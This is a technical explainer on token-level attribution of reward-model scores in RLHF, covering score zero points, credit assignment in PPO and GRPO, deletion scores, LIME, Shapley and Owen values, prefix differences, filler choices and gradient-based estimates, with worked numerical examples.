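# Attributing a reward model's score to the tokens of a response

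## How a reward model scores a response, and what dividing the score means

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, an estimate of how much people (or an AI model standing in for them) would like that response. Developers use it to train chatbots. The chatbot writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

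A reward model's score doesn't show which parts of the response produced it. If a 400-token answer scores 2.3, the score could come from the correct figure in the second sentence or from the polite opening. Token attribution assigns each token or phrase a share of the score. Researchers do this by removing text, following gradients or reading attention weights. With any of these methods, they need to know what the score represents and what a share of it could mean.

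### From tokens to one number

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention step, where every position takes in a weighted mix of information from other positions, and a second step that transforms each position separately. Most reward models start from a left-to-right model, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. Only the last token's vector can therefore reflect the whole prompt and response, so these reward models compute the score from that vector.

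An ordinary language model turns that last vector into probabilities for the next token. To get a reward model, developers remove the layer that does this and put one weight vector in its place. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes this construction for a model with 6 billion parameters, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert's textbook, still gives it as the default. In symbols,

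$$r(x,y) = w^\top h_T(x,y) + b,$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $h_T$ the vector at the last token after the final layer, $w$ the learned weight vector and $b$ a constant. The response-level score is $r(x,y)$.

Because the formula is linear and the vector $h_T$ is the sum of what each layer added to it, the score splits exactly into one term per layer component. This doesn't divide the score among tokens, because each term already blends many of them. The terms can also be a poor guide to how much each component affects the score. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, swapped the activity of individual components between a preferred and a rejected response in two open reward models and measured how the score moved. The rank correlation between a component's term and the effect of swapping it averaged −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. This result doesn't carry over directly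 to tokens, but it is a good reason not to trust a division merely because its parts add up to the score.

### Why the zero point is arbitrary

Reward models learn from pairs. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the choice to the scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

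Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. A gap of 1 between two responses' scores means a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring one, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Scores of 1 and 0 give the same probability as scores of 101 and 100.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that one can add a different amount to the score for each prompt without changing the predicted preferences or the best policy (the model under training) under the usual training objective. The score's zero point is therefore a convention. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's team set it by adding a bias that gave human-written demonstrations an average score of 0.

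Suppose a response scores 3 and someone wants to divide that score among its thirty tokens. Subtracting 10 from every score would leave the reward model's preferences unchanged, but the total to divide among the same tokens would become −7. The sensible quantity to divide is therefore the difference between the response's score and the score of a reference input, which is some neutral text or embedding under the same prompt. Any constant added to every score cancels in this difference.

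Preference data also doesn't determine how much each word in a response was worth to the annotators, and a reference input doesn't fix this. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) considers rewards that arrive token by token and proves that many different per-token rewards, related by potential-based shaping, produce identical preferences between complete responses. An attribution can therefore describe what a particular trained network does with the words, but it can't recover the annotators' opinion of each one, because the data doesn't contain it.

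### Attribution, completeness and faithfulness

The standard definition of an attribution comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Given a network, an input with $n$ features and a reference input, an attribution is a list of numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to the output relative to the reference. They argue that a reference is needed because blaming a cause implies comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it. They use a black image as the reference for images and suggest an all-zero embedding for text. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses the reward model's padding token as the reference, which is the filler symbol that brings texts in a batch to equal length.

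An attribution satisfies completeness if the shares add up to the difference between the two scores:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = r(x,y) - r(x,y'),$$

with $y'$ as the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues also recommend a reference whose output is near zero, because one can then read the shares as a division of the output itself. For a reward model this advice has little force, since a score near zero mostly reflects where somebody put the zero. There is a further worry about references made of filler. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that scores from comparison data are meaningful only between items that similar training comparisons connect. Presumably no annotator ever compared a real answer with a string of padding tokens, so the score of such a string is an extrapolation.

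Completeness only requires the token scores to add up to the right total. A uniform split, which gives every token the same share, satisfies it without showing which tokens affected the score. An accurate and informative measurement can also violate it. Suppose a response states the correct answer twice, and the reward model adds 2 points if the answer appears at least once. Deleting either statement alone leaves the score unchanged, but deleting both lowers it by 2 points. The deletion scores, meaning the changes in the score when one piece is removed and the rest stays, are therefore both 0. They are correct, but they don't sum to 2. Dividing the joint effect between the two statements requires a rule that the reward model doesn't supply.

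People usually want an attribution to be faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates faithfulness from plausibility. A plausible explanation convinces a human reader, while a faithful one reflects how the model actually reached its output. A token attribution is therefore faithful to the degree that its numbers track what the score depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can't measure this, since anyone who could tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. A heat map that highlights "correct" and "thank you" may look right to everyone and still be wrong about the network. They also think that perfect faithfulness will probably never exist, and that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Heat maps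 assume that parts of a text contribute independently, and this assumption fails when a response states its answer twice.

### How reinforcement learning uses the score

The policy writes its response one token at a time, and reinforcement learning treats each token as an action. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and each action appends a token to it. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the reward as zero at every step except the last, where it is $r(x,y)$. This is called a sparse reward, whereas a dense reward would be nonzero at many tokens.

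Developers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from, so that the policy optimises

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current policy writes $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The logarithm is a sum over tokens, so the penalty can arrive token by token, but as Chan and colleagues note, it carries no information about how to raise the score.

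The algorithm must then work out which of several hundred choices led to the reward. This is the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as responses get longer. Zhang's survey of the subject, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), puts a typical early RLHF response at about 500 tokens, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on competition mathematics at about 23,000, and software agents' runs in one reported setup at about 131,000.

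The algorithms in common use raise or lower the probability of each token the policy wrote in proportion to that token's advantage. The advantage is how much more reward followed the token than the policy would have earned on average from the same point. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also limits how far one round of updates can move any token's probability, estimates the advantage with a second network, the value function. This network predicts from each prefix of the response how much reward is still to come. If the prediction is 0.4 before a token and 0.7 after it, the token's advantage is about 0.3. PPO therefore already divides credit among tokens, but the division is only as accurate as the value function's predictions. On mathematical reasoning tasks, *VinePPO* (2024) found that PPO's value network barely beat chance at ranking candidate next steps.

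Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without a value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in that paper's experiments, and computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3, the standard deviation is about 1.87, and the best response gets an advantage of about 1.6. Adding 10 to all four scores leaves the advantages unchanged, so the arbitrary zero point has no effect here either. But every token of the best response gets the same 1.6, including any that made it worse. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which one wrongly selected column makes a generated query fail and the penalty applies to the whole response. Zhang considers equal credit crude but workable for shorter responses.

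A process reward model scores each step of a reasoning trace, not only the finished response. It is usually trained on labels for individual steps, which cost more to collect than one label per response. *DeepSeekMath* also tried step scores, giving each token the sum of the normalised scores from that token onward, and this worked better than a single score at the end. A language-model judge is an ordinary language model instructed to grade responses, and training uses its written verdict as the reward. The judge has no weight vector $w$, but one can still delete a sentence from the response and see whether the verdict changes.

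### Dependence, reading and credit

When people ask which tokens were responsible for a score, they may want to know which tokens would change the score if altered, which tokens the reward model's attention weights go to, or which of the policy's choices deserve credit during training. These questions can have different answers for the same response.

A score can depend little on a token that deserves a lot of credit. Suppose that halfway through a solution the policy writes "However", and this leads it to notice and repair a mistake. Deleting "However" from the finished text probably hardly changes the score, because the repair is still there. But the word deserves a lot of credit, because without it the policy might have carried the mistake through to the end. Deletion misses this because it keeps the rest of the response fixed, when a different choice of token could have changed what followed.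 *TPPO* (2026) gives an exact definition of credit for tasks with a single reward for success at the end: a token's true advantage is the change it makes in the probability of eventual success.

A token can also have a large effect on the score without being much of a choice. Removing the closing bracket from a program makes the program fail, and the score may collapse. But the policy would have written that bracket almost every time, so there was hardly a choice to reward. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) explicitly requires that, of two actions with equal effects, the one the policy would have taken anyway should get less credit. The share of a response that consists of real choices has to be measured, and it may be small. *VinePPO* found that most reasoning steps gave little or no advantage over the step before. *ASTERISM* (2026), summarising other work on tasks with checkable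 answers, reports that updating only the tokens where the policy was uncertain matches or beats updating all of them.

An attention weight is the proportion in which one position's information enters a mix. It doesn't measure what later steps do with that information, so how much the model reads from a word is different from how much the word changes the score. Attention weights are also never negative, so a word that lowered the score by two points can have the same weight as one that raised it by two.

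Zhang argues that a claim about credit means little unless the alternative is specified: which other token might have stood there, who would have continued the text, and how the result would have been scored. Changing any of these changes the quantity. The survey warns against combining predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution into one number called "credit", and papers that reuse attributions for training run this risk.

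### Two uses for an attribution

One use of attribution is auditing a reward model before training a policy on it. Training pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highly, so developers want to know whether the score depends on correct content or on a confident tone. An unfaithful attribution is worse than none, because it directs the auditor to the wrong words.

The other use is as a dense reward. Chan and colleagues spread the final score over the response in proportion to the reward model's attention weights. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* replaces each token with padding, records the change in reward and turns the changes into weights for distributing the reward. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) explicitly borrows the mask-and-measure procedure that interpretability researchers developed for image classifiers and uses it to produce a training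 signal. This use succeeds if the policy learns faster or ends up better. Faithfulness to the reward model doesn't guarantee either, and a perfectly faithful attribution would give a large reward to the closing bracket.

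## Attribution by removing or replacing text

The most direct way to find out what a word contributes to a response's score is to remove the word and score the response again. Several attribution methods build on this experiment, differing in which words they remove together, what they put in their place and how they combine the resulting scores. Almost all need only the reward model's output, so they also work on language-model judges and on models available only through an API.

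### Deletion scores

The deletion score of token $i$ is

$$d_i = r(x,y) - r(x,y_{-i}),$$

where $y_{-i}$ is the response without that token, or with something neutral in its place. A response of $N$ tokens takes $N+1$ calls to the reward model, one for the full text and one for each token. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* uses gradients to estimate these scores without the $N$ extra calls.

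Deletion scores become hard to interpret when words depend on each other. Here is a constructed example. A film review ends in "not bad", and a reward model gives these scores to four versions of it, with everything before those two words unchanged:

| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "not" | −0.2 |
| "bad" | −1.0 |
| "not bad" | 0.6 |

Deleting "not" from "not bad" lowers the score from 0.6 to −1.0, so the deletion score of "not" is 1.6. Deleting "bad" lowers the score to −0.2, so its deletion score is 0.8. These deletion scores add up to 2.4, although the two words together raise the score by only 0.6. Deleting either word destroys the phrase, so both deletion scores include the whole loss. When a response states its answer twice, the deletion scores add up to too little instead. Deleting either statement leaves the other in place, so both deletion scores are 0.

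### LIME: fitting a line to many damaged copies

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced, removes many words at a time. It makes copies of the response with random sets of tokens missing, scores every copy, and then looks for the simple additive formula that best predicts those scores. If $z_i$ is 1 when a copy keeps token $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, LIME chooses the coefficients $\phi$ that minimise

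$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big[r(z) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_i z_i\Big]^2 + \Omega(\phi).$$

Here $r(z)$ is the score of the damaged copy, $\pi(z)$ is a weight that is larger for copies close to the original, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the formula simple, for instance by pushing most coefficients to zero. The coefficient $\phi_i$ is the attribution for token $i$. Each copy takes one call to score, and the user chooses how many copies to score. Without the penalty, determining the $N+1$ coefficients takes at least $N+1$ calls.

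The paper tested whether such explanations help people judge a model. Non-experts who saw them could pick which of two classifiers would generalise better, and they improved a poor text classifier by removing misleading features. Someone auditing a reward model wants to do something similar.

The coefficients depend heavily on the weights $\pi$, as "not bad" shows. It has only four versions, so there is no need to sample. With no penalty and a weight that halves with each missing word, the fit gives "not" a coefficient of 1.0 and "bad" 0.2. If all four versions have equal weight, the coefficients are 0.7 and −0.1, so "bad" changes sign. If the version with both words missing has zero weight, the fit returns the deletion scores, 1.6 and 0.8. The reward model is the same in all three cases. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compares weighting schemes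 and also finds that the choice significantly changes how a fit divides non-linear effects among features.

Sampling is a second source of variation, because two runs on a long response use different damaged copies and can return different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty, and warns against overlooking them. Repeating the fit with a new random seed takes little compute and can reveal variation from sampling, but it can't reveal a bad choice of weights.

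### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among the members. In an attribution the members, or players, are the tokens. Let $v(S)$ be the score when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of token $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,N\}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

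The bracket is the change in score when token $i$ is added to the tokens in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly those tokens come before $i$ if all $N$ tokens are added in random order. So the Shapley value is the average change in score from adding a token, taken over every possible order.

The words in "not bad" can be added in two orders. If "not" is added first, it changes the score by −0.2, and "bad" then adds 0.8. If "bad" is added first, it changes the score by −1.0, and "not" then adds 1.6. The average effect is 0.7 for "not" and −0.1 for "bad". These sum to 0.6, the total change from adding both words.

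Four properties recommend this rule:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v$ of the full text minus $v$ of the empty one. This is completeness under another name.
- Symmetry: two tokens with the same effect in every context get the same share.
- Null player: a token that never changes the score gets nothing.
- Linearity: if the score is the sum of two reward models' scores, each token's share is the sum of its shares under the two.

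Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule has all four properties. This is a strong argument for the rule, but a limited one, because the theorem takes the function $v$ as given. For a reward model, somebody first has to choose what text stands for "only these tokens are present". Each choice yields a different $v$ with its own Shapley values, all of which satisfy the four properties.

Computing exact Shapley values requires scoring all $2^N$ subsets of a response's $N$ tokens. For a 20-token response, that takes about a million calls to the reward model. An alternative is to sample some of the orders in which tokens are added and average over those, which takes about $N$ calls per order.

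Another is regression. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) showed that LIME's fit returns exactly the Shapley values, given the right weights and no penalty. For a copy that keeps $s$ of the $N$ tokens, the weight is

$$\pi(z) = \frac{N-1}{\binom{N}{s}\,s\,(N-s)}.$$

This weight is infinite for the complete text and for the empty one, so the fitted formula has to match both of those scores exactly. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) writes this requirement as a constraint on the fit. In the "not bad" example, the two coefficients must sum to 0.6, and the pair that best fits the scores of "not" alone and "bad" alone is 0.7 and −0.1. This regression method, Kernel SHAP, can use a sample of subsets instead of all of them. *An unexpected unity* tested it on two decision trees, one of which used only 3 of 100 features, and found that Kernel SHAP's estimates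 were much more accurate than averages over sampled orders.

In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied LIME and Shapley values to language-model reward models to train policies with the results. They illustrate the Shapley calculation with a made-up response, "I like apples", that scores 2.1. The single words score 0.3 ("I"), 0.5 ("like") and 1.2 ("apples"), the pairs score 0.9 ("I like"), 1.3 ("I" and "apples") and 1.7 ("like apples"), and the empty text scores 0. The resulting Shapley values are 0.32 for "I", 0.62 for "like" and 1.17 for "apples".

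### Owen values: grouping the tokens first

Most of the $2^N$ subsets are strange texts, such as every third word of an answer. Owen values leave out nearly all of them. The user arranges the tokens in a hierarchy, for example words within phrases within sentences. To score a word inside one group, the method keeps or removes every other group as a whole. The documentation of SHAP, the package most researchers use for Shapley values, describes the result as Shapley values computed recursively through the hierarchy.

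The saving is easiest to see with a binary tree, in which every group splits into two equal halves. At the top, the method scores the text with neither half, each half alone, and both. One level down, it splits each of the two groups and scores the results with the other group present and with it absent. Level $d$ has $2^d$ groups, and each needs $2^d$ different surroundings. The number of calls grows fourfold per level and totals $(2N^2+4)/3$ over the $\log_2 N$ levels. For 256 tokens this is 43,692 calls, where exact Shapley values would need about $10^{77}$. SHAP's *Exact explainer* has the same growth rates, quadratic for Owen values on a balanced tree and exponential for Shapley values.

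Owen values don't equal Shapley values in general, although Koo and colleagues state that they provably do. Their toy example is a counterexample. If "like apples" forms a group and "I" stands alone, only orders of arrival that keep "like" and "apples" next to each other count. The Owen values are then 0.35, 0.60 and 1.15, while the Shapley values are 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17. The differences are small because the words in the example barely interact. SHAP's documentation claims equality only for linear models, where a word's effect doesn't depend on the other words, so the order doesn't matter. The choice of hierarchy, which the reward model doesn't determine, can matter more when interactions are stronger.

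Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also compute Owen values in *SCAR* (Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards). Their method splits a response into tokens, phrases or sentences, arranges these units in a hierarchy with a heuristic parser, and uses the SHAP package to query the reward model on the subsets that the hierarchy allows. The paper itself describes this hierarchy, although Zhang's survey describes SCAR as estimating Shapley values by sampling. In one example, the reward model is a sentiment classifier for film reviews, and the policy wrote that some scenes, while initially disturbing to sit through, contributed to a deeply powerful and moving story. The words of "disturbing to sit through" get negative shares. "Powerful" gets 2.2 and "moving" gets 4.0, the largest share in the sentence. The full stop gets 0.8, slightly more than "story".

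### Prefix differences

A response arrives in one particular order, and a much cheaper method uses only that one. The prefix difference of token $t$ is

$$p_t = r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y_{\le t-1}),$$

the score of the response up to and including the token, minus the score up to the token before. When one adds up these differences, all the intermediate scores cancel, and what remains is the score of the full response minus the score of the prompt with no response at all. Completeness therefore holds automatically.

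*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) bases its method on this quantity. It runs a finished reward model once over the prompt and response, then applies the model's existing output layer to the vector at every position, not only the last. This gives all the prefix scores, because in a left-to-right model the vector at position $t$ is the same one the model would have produced if the text had stopped there. The attribution takes one pass plus $N$ inner products, which add almost no time. Unlike the other methods, it requires access to the vectors inside the model. In the paper's illustration, a user asks whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, and the word "Yes" at the start of the answer receives the largest share of the 0.8 total.

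Later papers describe RED differently. Zhang's survey describes it as a small linear probe, trained on the reward model's hidden states to predict each token's contribution. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) correctly describes it as taking differences between successive prefix scores. The original paper gives the formula above and stresses that the method needs no extra training and no change to the reward model.

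Reward models usually produce their official score at a special end-of-text token, which the prefixes don't contain. If the output at that token differs systematically from the output in mid-sentence, the token is credited with the whole jump even though it adds no content. Scoring each prefix with an end-of-text token attached would avoid this. It requires $N$ further evaluations, but these can reuse most of the computation.

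### Why the methods disagree

For "not bad", the methods disagree even about which word helped:

| Method | "not" | "bad" | Sum | Calls for $N$ tokens | Calls for 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion score | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 | $N+1$ | 257 |
| LIME, weight halving per missing word | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | chosen by the user | chosen by the user |
| Shapley value, exact | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.6 | $2^N$ | about $10^{77}$ |
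| Shapley value, 100 sampled orders | about 0.7 | about −0.1 | 0.6 | $100(N-1)+2$ | 25,502 |
| Owen value, balanced tree | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.6 | $(2N^2+4)/3$ | 43,692 |
| Prefix difference | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 pass | 1 pass |

All of these numbers are correct. They come from the same four scores but differ because each method compares different versions of the text. A deletion score measures a word's effect when all the other words are present. A prefix difference measures its effect when only the earlier words are present, so "not" gets a slightly negative value for the unfinished phrase and "bad" gets the whole increase from completing it. A Shapley value averages over both situations. An editor deciding which word to keep in a finished review needs the deletion scores, which are positive for both words. Someone who reads "bad: −0.1" as advice to delete the word would lower the score by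 0.8.

The methods diverge more when the words interact more strongly. In "I like apples", the deletion scores are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 and the prefix differences are 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, both close to the Shapley values. Before using a more elaborate method, one can check for interactions with little compute by adding up the deletion scores and comparing the sum with the drop in score when all the words are deleted at once. A large gap means that the words interact and that the choice of method will matter. A small gap is weaker evidence that they don't interact, because interactions in opposite directions can cancel.

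### The size of a unit

Any of these methods can work on phrases or sentences instead of tokens. If "not bad" is one unit, it gets 0.6 under every method that satisfies completeness, and there is no need to divide that score between the two words. Tokens are often poor units because many are fragments of words, and deleting half a word leaves a misspelling whose score has little to do with the word's meaning.

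Larger units also take much less computation. Exact Shapley values for a response of eight sentences take $2^8 = 256$ calls, about as many as plain deletion scores for 256 tokens, and Owen values take 44. Cao and colleagues use single tokens for very short responses, phrases for medium-length ones and sentences for long ones. The phrases come from a constituency parse, a grammatical analysis that nests words in noun phrases, verb phrases and clauses.

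If a 40-word sentence contains one false figure among true statements, a sentence-level share can at best show that something in the sentence lowered the score, not which words did. A sensible compromise is to score sentences first and then split only those with large shares, as a top-down hierarchy of Owen values does. This can miss a sentence whose good and bad parts balance out.

### What goes in the gap

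After removing a unit, a method must either put something in its place or join the neighbouring words. Simple deletion joins them, which can change the meaning or break the grammar. Deleting "not" turns "The answer is not 12" into "The answer is 12", a fluent sentence with a different meaning. Deleting "in" turns "She lives in Paris" into "She lives Paris", which means the same but is ungrammatical. A drop in the score can therefore come from lost content in the first example and from bad grammar in the second.

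SCAR fills the gaps with empty spaces. Koo and colleagues use a mask token in their worked example, which gives "I [MASK] apples". Encoder models such as BERT are trained with mask tokens, but most reward models are built from left-to-right models, whose tokenizers usually don't define one. When the tokenizer has no mask token, SHAP's text tool inserts an ellipsis by default, and it can also merge a run of missing tokens into a single ellipsis. A reward model trained on chat responses may treat dots in the middle of a sentence as hesitation or a truncated quotation. None of these fillers, padding tokens included, is completely neutral, so it is worth computing at least a few attributions with two different fillers to see whether they agree.

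The filler also determines the score of the empty response, which is the baseline for the Shapley values. Cao and colleagues define this score as 0, so the shares add up to exactly $r(x,y)$. A real reward model will rarely give blank text a score of 0, because the zero point of its scale is arbitrary. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the average score of complete answers from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning ranged from −3.0 to 14.4, depending on the setup. If the software scores the blank text like any other, the shares add up to the difference between the full response's score and the blank text's score. Shapley values are usually interpreted this way for tabular data. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) describes them as dividing the difference between one prediction and the average prediction.

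Setting the blank score to 0 by hand shifts every unit's Shapley value by the same amount. The empty set enters each value with weight $1/N$, so if the blanks actually score $c$, replacing $c$ with 0 adds $c/N$ to every share. With 30 units and blanks that score −3, every unit loses 0.1. The ranking of the units doesn't change, but a small positive share can become negative just because of where the scale's zero lies. For reading an attribution, it is better to keep the measured blank score and report it.

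### The objection from incomplete texts

All these methods score texts with words missing or the ending cut off, but developers train reward models on complete responses. When the score changes, part of the change may occur because the altered text is unlike the model's training data. If a reward model gives lower scores to ungrammatical text, removing almost any word from a fluent sentence lowers its score, so articles and punctuation marks get positive shares for keeping the sentence grammatical. This may explain why the full stop in SCAR's example is worth 0.8, though the example alone isn't enough to tell. Cao and colleagues list as a limitation that their method assumes the reward model can meaningfully score partial sequences, and note that this assumption fails for rule-based rewards that only check a final answer.

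This problem has long existed outside language models. For its simplest estimates, *A Unified Approach* assumes that features are independent, which lets the method freely mix values from different examples. This assumption does not hold for words in a sentence, which depend strongly on one another.

The objection can be made formal for prefix differences. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained on comparisons of full responses may assign arbitrary scores to partial ones. The training loss contains only the scores of complete responses, so two networks can give the same score to every complete response and different scores to every prefix. The theorem doesn't show that this is typical. Real networks share most of their computation between positions, and a half-finished good answer probably does tend to score higher than a half-finished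 bad one, though training doesn't guarantee it.

One remedy is to train the reward model on prefixes as well. *A Critical Look* does this by giving every prefix the label of its full response, preferred or rejected. These labels are noisy, since a rejected response may go wrong only in its last sentence. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes to score a prefix by the best complete response that could follow it. Training alternates between the usual loss on pairs of full responses and a second loss that pulls each prefix's score toward the score of its best next token.

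Under that definition, prefix differences are never positive in a perfectly trained model, because the best completion available after a token can't be better than the best one available before it. A token can only lower the score, by ruling out good continuations, or leave it unchanged. Both remedies also produce a new reward model. An attribution computed on it describes the new model, so it is little help to someone who needs to audit the old one.

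The other reply is to keep the reward model and stop giving it damaged text. Cao and colleagues say that ideally $v(S)$ would be the expected reward when the units in $S$ stay fixed and the policy fills in the rest:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,Y) \mid Y_S = y_S\big].$$

The reward model then scores only complete responses. In the "not bad" example, the value of the fragment "not" would be the average score of phrases such as "not good", "not bad" and "not worth seeing", weighted by how often the policy writes them.

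Cao and colleagues instead use blanks as a practical approximation, which is understandable given how much computation the ideal of sampling fillings would take. Owen values for eight sentences need 44 scores, 43 of them for incomplete versions of the response. Sampling eight fillings for each incomplete version would mean generating 344 new responses to attribute the score of one. Sampling is also awkward because a left-to-right model can easily continue a text but has no direct way to fill a hole in the middle so that the result fits the words that follow.

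Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, solve this for a hole of one token. Their aim is to measure how much each word of a prompt matters to a language model's answer. They don't delete the word but average over every token that could stand in its place. Each candidate counts in proportion to its probability given the text on both sides, which they obtain from ordinary next-token probabilities with Bayes' rule. The same construction would give a deletion score for a reward model:

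$$d_i = r(x,y) - \sum_{u} P(u \mid x, y_{-i})\, r(x, y_{i \to u}),$$

where $y_{i \to u}$ is the response with token $u$ at position $i$. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the full sum is out of the question, but a handful of likely candidates per position might come close, for a few times the cost of ordinary deletion.

The policy can complete a prefix by writing the rest of the response, so there is no gap to fill. *VinePPO* estimates a prefix's value as the average reward of several sampled continuations. Zhang calculates that this takes $K \cdot L$ extra continuations for $K$ samples at each of $L$ positions. For a 256-token response and eight samples, that is 2,048 continuations, or roughly 260,000 generated tokens. Zhang also warns that feeding a prefix back in as text isn't exactly the same as resuming the original run, and recommends repeating identical branches to measure how much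 the results vary by chance.

A share computed with blanks depends on the reward model and the filler, and using resampled text instead adds a dependence on the policy. The share can then change after every training update, even though the reward model stays the same. This is appropriate for assigning credit to the policy's choices. An auditor interested only in the reward model would have to use one fixed language model to write the replacements and name it with the results.

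## Attribution by gradients

Measuring the effect of replacing each token exactly requires a separate run of the reward model for every token. Anyone with access to the model's weights can instead estimate all the effects at once from the gradient of the score. The estimate takes very little computation, but it can miss tokens that matter, and it depends on the vector chosen to represent a missing token.

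### One backward pass for every token

Let $e_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, $E$ the list of all the response's embeddings, and $r(E)$ the score with the prompt held fixed. Choose a null embedding $e_\varnothing$ to stand for "no token here". The exact effect of token $i$ is then

$$d_i = r(E) - r(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}),$$

where $E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}$ has the null embedding in position $i$. This is a deletion score with filler in the gap, so the response keeps its length and the other tokens keep their positions.

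The gradient $\nabla_{e_i} r(E)$ is a vector with one entry per coordinate of the embedding. Each entry gives the rate at which the score rises as that coordinate increases. If these rates stayed constant all the way from $e_i$ to $e_\varnothing$, the new score would be

$$r(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}) \approx r(E) + \nabla_{e_i} r(E)^\top (e_\varnothing - e_i).$$

Putting this into the definition of $d_i$ cancels $r(E)$ and leaves the first-order estimate:

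$$d_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} r(E)^\top (e_i - e_\varnothing).$$

If the embeddings are $e_i = (2, 1)$ and $e_\varnothing = (1, 3)$ and the gradient is $(0.4, -0.2)$, the estimate is $0.4 \times 1 + (-0.2) \times (-2) = 0.8$.

The saving in computation comes from backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients. A forward pass computes the score, then a backward pass works back through the layers to compute the score's gradient with respect to every token's embedding. If the model's weights are frozen, the backward pass takes roughly as much computation as the forward pass. Attributing the score to the tokens of a 500-token response therefore takes the equivalent of about two forward passes, compared with 501 for exact replacement. Backpropagation needs more memory, because the backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass.

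If the null embedding is the zero vector, the estimate becomes $\nabla_{e_i} r(E)^\top e_i$, or gradient times embedding, which is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ in the example. For any other null embedding, the estimate is gradient times embedding minus $\nabla_{e_i} r(E)^\top e_\varnothing$. The subtracted term differs from token to token because each position has its own gradient, so changing the null embedding can change how the tokens rank and the signs of their estimates.

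### Where the estimate fails

Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example of how a gradient can miss an effect entirely:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x).$$

This function is 0 at $x = 0$, rises to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ its gradient is 0. With 0 as the reference input, the first-order estimate is $0 \times (2 - 0) = 0$, although moving from 0 to 2 raises $f$ from 0 to 1. This problem is called saturation. SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradient over randomly perturbed copies of the input, helps here only if the perturbations are large enough to reach below $x = 1$.

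Language models have flat regions of this kind. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, tested the same first-order estimate for finding the internal components of a language model that matter for a given output. Each component takes the place of a token, and its activity on a second prompt takes the place of the null embedding. The estimate ranked many important components far too low, especially among those that determine attention weights. When an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, a small change in such a component's activity hardly moves the weight, while fully replacing that activity can move it a long way.

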